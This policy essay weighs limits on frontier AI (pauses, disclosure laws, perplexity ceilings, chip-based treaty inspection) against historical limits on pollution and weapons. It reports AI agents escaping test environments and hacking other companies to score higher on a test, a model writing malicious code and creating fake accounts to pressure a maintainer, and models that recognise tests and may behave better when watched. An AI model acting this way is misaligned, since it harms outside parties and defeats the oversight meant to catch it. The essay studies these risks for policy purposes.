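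AE Studio proposes preferential government contracts, a step towards such a commitment for AI safety, but does not specify a product, price or test. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest competitive prizes for pro-worker tools, which would also let a public buyer pay for results. A true advance commitment might promise a fixed price for software that finds hidden backdoors. Independent testers would plant backdoors in many models, and the buyer would pay only if the software found, say, 95% of them with few false alarms. Companies could not collect the money by relabelling other research. Canale's experiment suggests such software is needed.

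Nobody could write a similar contract for a method of controlling superintelligence, because researchers could not safely test whether the method worked. They can test a vaccine by counting infections among people who have received it, but a failed trial of a control method would mean losing control of the system. Even the backdoor contract would have a gap, because software that finds planted faults might miss those that arise naturally. Advance commitments therefore work better for testing tools and defences against known attacks than for the hardest problems in alignment.

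### When one unsafe system is enough

The harm from fossil fuels grows with each tonne of emissions. If clean power replaces 90% of fossil fuels, it prevents roughly 90% of their emissions, and the remaining coal plants do no more damage than before. Some harms from AI add up in the same way, but a single system could cause a catastrophe if it escaped human control or helped someone release a dangerous virus.

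Suppose n of 100 advanced AI systems are unsafe. If each unsafe system has an independent chance q of causing a catastrophe, and the safe ones never cause one, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Unsafe systems | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% |

Replacing 90 of the 100 unsafe systems with safer ones cuts the risk by more than four-fifths if each unsafe system is only slightly dangerous, but barely reduces it if each is very dangerous. Newman makes a related point about thresholds. Each tenth of a degree of warming does a little more damage, and most AI risks may grow gradually too, but there could be a level of ability at which a system can break free of human control. Nobody knows where that level is.

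Market share could still matter if safe systems can protect people from unsafe ones, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before an attacker uses them. It also matters who holds the remaining share, because one unsafe system among the leaders could be harder to manage than ten that are years behind. A subsidy that led the three or four leading developers to adopt better methods could therefore reduce the risk more than one that reached hundreds of small companies.

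The comparison with energy fits AI that augments workers better than it fits AI designed to reduce catastrophic risks. Each employer that gives its workers an AI tool instead of fully automating their jobs prevents some job losses, whatever other employers do. With catastrophic risks, even if most developers adopted a safer product, governments would still have to deal with the few that refused.

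## Whether limits on AI could work as earlier limits did

Some developers may refuse a safer system no matter how good it is, and stopping them requires some limit. AI companies and governments proposed many limits in 2026 and adopted a few. Most resemble limits that people tried earlier on other technologies.

| Kind of limit | Earlier example | Counterpart for AI | What it needs | Status in early December 2026 |
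|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause by developers | The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA | OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in training | A decision by each company | Voluntary and short |
| Standards and inspection | Exhaust limits | The EU's AI Act, state laws, bills in Congress | Reliable tests and a regulator with power over sales | In force in the EU and California; New York follows in January; no federal law |
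| Agreed ceiling | Limits on missiles | Plans from the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI | A shared measure and outside checks | Proposed |
| Treaty | The Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspection of chips and data centres | Agreement between the United States and China | None |

### Pauses by developers

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures within a few days, including those of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow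 down yet.

OpenAI has paused training after security incidents. On 21 July it disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced a pause in training (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, August 2026). It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a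 central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

In late November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, citing concern about AI systems that improve themselves, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

A leading company can evidently stop quickly and survive the loss, although The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as writing that the September pause had "a real competitive cost". But OpenAI was repairing its own containment, which it had reason to do anyway. It decided alone when to restart, and its rivals had no duty to wait. The biologists of 1974, by contrast, asked every laboratory in their field to wait until a meeting could settle common rules.

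The closest thing to common rules is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all three. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties and does not limit what the companies may build.

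### Laws on disclosure and inspection

The European Union has gone furthest in limiting AI. Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

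The Commission may open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI this month, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report, because agents from both companies escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's exemption for research covers such tests. A similar exemption would hardly matter for cars, which can't pollute a city before they leave the factory, but an AI model can do harm during testing.

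In the United States, the states have acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue. Neither law limits how capable a model may be, so both are closer to a rule requiring carmakers to publish their emissions than to the exhaust limits of 1970.

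The laws also have to specify which models they cover, and the computing power used in training is proving a poor test. California defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below that threshold, some far below, although several pushed the frontier forward. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations, which covers more models, but better training methods will make any fixed threshold less useful.

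Congress has several stronger proposals before it but has passed none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Under the draft, the government would place evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It comes closer than any other American proposal to a technology-forcing standard, because a company that could not show its model was safe might have to wait. The White House, by contrast, has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026), though this is not law either.

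### Ceilings that the companies propose

In September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and in November he outlined legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and government control over the pace of frontier AI. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei still thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

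The wait would restrict companies more as AI development sped up. Suppose each generation of models helps to build the next. If a generation takes a year, a 90-day wait matters little. If AI researchers cut that to two weeks, a company could build 26 generations in a year without the limit, but no more than four with it (or six, if the wait were 60 days). To enforce the limit, an inspector would have to know what a company's staff and agents do with a model that nobody outside the company has seen, so the plan depends on on-site evaluators. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some evaluators of this kind.

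On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that the companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Rupture Brief points out that they name no outside verifier or government overseer. Without one, each company would judge for itself whether it had reached a limit and whether its safeguards were adequate.

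### Checking a treaty through chips

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a country may build. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but unlike a limit on AI systems, a hotline doesn't need inspectors.

Researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors could check a limit on training. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model, proposes a method with four steps:

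1. Countries track advanced chips from the factory, so that inspectors know who owns them.
2. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training.
3. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run.
4. Inspectors take a sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to see if the fingerprints match the record.

Random sampling makes inspection practical. If someone uses a share *f* of a country's chips for forbidden training, and inspectors examine *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of those chips is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If the share is 1%, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of detection, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. If it is 0.1%, inspectors need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance.

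Like the nuclear inspectors who missed Iraq's secret programme, these inspectors could sample only what a country had declared. Detecting undeclared training would depend on how hard it is to hide a data centre. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes roughly 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard AI chip of 2023, running at 40% of their top speed. With cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, which is hard to conceal from a satellite or an electricity company. If better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of ten, 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts would be enough, about as much power as a large hospital uses. Koopmanschap and Barten's "enforcement breaking point" lies somewhere in this decline in the computing needed, and Anthropic's disclosure about Claude suggests that developers are reducing it quickly.

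Governments do not yet run inspections like these. The United States does have export controls, which since 19 November have also covered advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports three further chip bills. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to confirm where exported chips are. This requirement could become the first step of Shavit's method, but for now its purpose is to keep chips from a rival, whereas a treaty would need that rival to cooperate.

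### Perplexity as a yardstick

An exhaust limit worked because regulators could state it in grams per mile. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity as a common unit for AI. Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. This stage is known as pretraining. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, then

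loss = average of −ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 at the point where models began solving open problems in mathematics, which means the typical *p* rose from 37% to 47%. This small improvement in prediction accompanied an enormous change in ability, and nobody foresaw which abilities would appear at which loss. Regulators could use loss to measure a model's progress, but they could not work out from loss alone where danger begins.

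Perplexity does have real advantages. Developers can measure it before anyone uses the model, and it kept registering progress while models outgrew many ordinary tests, as Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, acknowledges. It also revealed something that outsiders had not been able to see. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, a drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years, and at the new one it takes less than eight months. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen code to test on.)

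On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

The loss reflects only pretraining, so it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards. Kaplan compares the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability:

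| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks companies could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might pass as ordinary changes in method.

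Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train its models on thousands of simulated tasks, and has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to recent incidents. A limit on pretraining could raise one risk while lowering another, as happened when carmakers in the 1960s reduced one pollutant and increased another.

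These objections count against perplexity as the only limit. Pachocki himself wants to combine it with other measurements, and Kaplan would add the finished model's ability, its skill at evading monitors, and how much it speeds up AI research. Each company now tests on its own code, so their figures are not comparable, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better methods while a ceiling was in place. If somebody stole those methods, or the ceiling was lifted, progress could jump most of the way to where it would have been without it. They still favour the proposal, because the delay is useful in itself and the first version of a standard can be improved.

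The same weakness affects older rules. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (January 2025) warned that lawmakers were assuming that bigger pretraining was the only way to make AI more capable. He also thought gains from pretraining might be slowing. OpenAI's figures for 2026 contradict that, but o1 and o3 support his warning about other methods.

### Tests that models can recognise

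Measuring what a finished model does, as Kaplan suggests, raises the same problem as Volkswagen's software, because the model may detect that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test questions and records of real use, and asked which was which. For a randomly chosen test and real case, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

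Models have become much more capable since then. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute then replayed the scenario with other models. Its paper *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often identified the scenario as a test in their output. The newer models may be safer, or they may behave better when they detect signs of a test. The attack rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

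Perplexity largely avoids this problem because it measures how well a model predicts text, not how it behaves. Regulators would still want both kinds of evidence, since a company can manipulate its model's perplexity and a model can manipulate a test of its behaviour. Car regulators eventually added road tests, and the equivalent for AI would be to examine records of what models do in ordinary work. The evaluators in Amodei's plan would be well placed to do this.

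### A small industry with few suppliers

Supporters of limits can point out that regulating AI involves far fewer people than regulating greenhouse gas emissions. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner writes that billions of people and businesses emit greenhouse gases, whereas the future of AI currently depends on "a handful of frontier labs" and at most about two dozen governments. The signatures of six company leaders at the White House covered most frontier AI development in the United States.

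AI chips come from fewer producers than the chemicals limited by the ozone treaty did, and their supply is much more concentrated than that of uranium ore. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train advanced AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns. A limit on AI could therefore start with a few factories in countries allied with the United States.

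The AI industry also seems unusually willing to accept limits. Steve Newman writes in Second Thoughts that for much of the history of the climate movement, few people in the fossil fuel business admitted there was a problem, while many AI researchers admit there is one with AI. Leaders of the field went further in September 2026, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. By contrast, DuPont did not endorse international limits on CFCs until twelve years after the first scientific warning.

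Obstruction helps more in AI than in energy. Newman notes that red tape now mostly delays clean energy projects, so it slows the solution to climate change as well as its causes. Delaying AI gives researchers more time to make it safe, though it also delays the benefits. Some of that delay is unplanned. Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, cites an estimate that local opposition has halted or held up about $156 billion of data centre investment in the United States. Opponents of nuclear power had a similarly crude effect by helping to make reactors expensive.

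Companies can also copy each other's good practices without a law requiring it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the employers they turned down, and he says those employers soon take an interest in the practice. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the field to have this influence, so it pushes its rivals to develop AI faster as well as more carefully.

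All this makes limits on today's leading AI developers quite feasible, if governments want them. It is weaker evidence that the limits would last, because the number of capable developers is likely to grow.

### Rivals close behind

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, it cannot recall them, and users can strip out the safeguards. If American companies stopped at a ceiling and nobody else did, freely available models might reach it within a year.

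But the followers' progress depends partly on the leaders. American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) quotes an American official saying Washington sees this as the main reason the gap has narrowed, though people close to the Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Chinese companies have also relied on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects to make major releases half as often if it loses access to those chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). A ceiling on the leaders would probably slow the followers too, but no one knows by how much.

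Barnett and colleagues would say that rivalry between governments is the real obstacle, since AI could give one side the quick and overwhelming advantage that they think makes restraint impossible. Amodei partly agrees, arguing that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, but that they have enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping chips from it. The Chinese government may see this much as the Soviet government saw the Baruch Plan, as a request to accept limits while the other side stays ahead.

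Chinese leaders may still have their own reasons to want limits. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a campaigner, recalls that climate activists long saw China as wrecking climate efforts, then watched it build most of the world's solar panels. That is a good reason not to assume China will oppose limits on AI. But China profited from making panels, and it would not profit in the same way from holding back AI. The 1963 test ban is a closer parallel, because two rivals that distrusted each other agreed to ban only the kinds of nuclear test each could detect, and neither had to give up its weapons.

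Companies have rivals at home as well. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The suspicion is reasonable because audits and resident evaluators cost a rich company relatively little, and a limit near the present frontier would protect the companies already there.

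Parts of the plan do not fit the charge of self-interest, though. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should be a floor on which states can build, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A firm writing rules to suit itself would more likely ask for the opposite on both points. Even if the company is acting out of self-interest, the limits could still work. DuPont had commercial reasons to back limits on CFCs, and the ozone treaty worked. A better test of the plan is whether its limits would stop Anthropic and OpenAI from doing something they would otherwise do. A wait of 60 to 90 days would do that if an outsider enforced it.

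### Decades for the climate, years for AI

In the 1950s, scientists began to see climate change as a potentially serious problem. Newman dates the first World Climate Conference to 1979, the Kyoto Protocol to 1997 and the Paris Agreement to 2015. This slow pace was tolerable, up to a point, because the worst damage lies decades or centuries ahead. *Resources* contrasts this with AI, where some experts expect catastrophic risks within several years.

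Forecasts for AI vary widely. According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback, said in November 2026 that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

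The earlier limits were slow by comparison. The ozone treaty came 13 years after the first warning, and carmakers took about 11 years to meet the exhaust limits of 1970. If the July 2026 letter counts as the warning, a treaty at the pace of the ozone agreement would arrive in 2039, just before Erdil's median date and long after Patel's. Recent diplomacy has been no faster. After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in November 2026 to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, and they have not decided whether the rules will be binding.

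National laws can take effect sooner, but not immediately. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the main provisions would start in mid-2028. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

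Newman argued in about 2023 that campaigners should plan for the long term, because the most serious risks were still some way off. They have much less time for that now. His advice to build the organisations first and settle the details later has held up better. The climate law that Congress passed in 2022 owed much of its quality to groups that had spent years preparing policies and getting to know politicians.

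A crisis may not make people act faster by itself. *Notes from the other existential risk* points to Hurricane Sandy and the 2022 floods in Pakistan, which did not lead to change close to the scale of the problem, and predicts that the shock over OpenAI's escaped agents will also fade unless a broad movement keeps up the pressure. But people have sometimes acted fast. Biologists organised their pause within about a year of the experiments that worried them, and President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within two weeks of the news about Dolly. Only a few people had to agree in each case, and the same is true of a ceiling among the leading AI companies. Those companies went from an open letter in July to competing proposals for a ceiling in November.

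An early limit on AI could make a stronger one possible, as the first cut in CFCs made a full ban possible. If a 90-day wait or a modest ceiling slowed AI by even a year or two, governments could use that time to build the inspections that a stronger limit requires. But a slowdown among American companies would provide less time if their rivals kept going, and talks with China have so far produced only a hotline.
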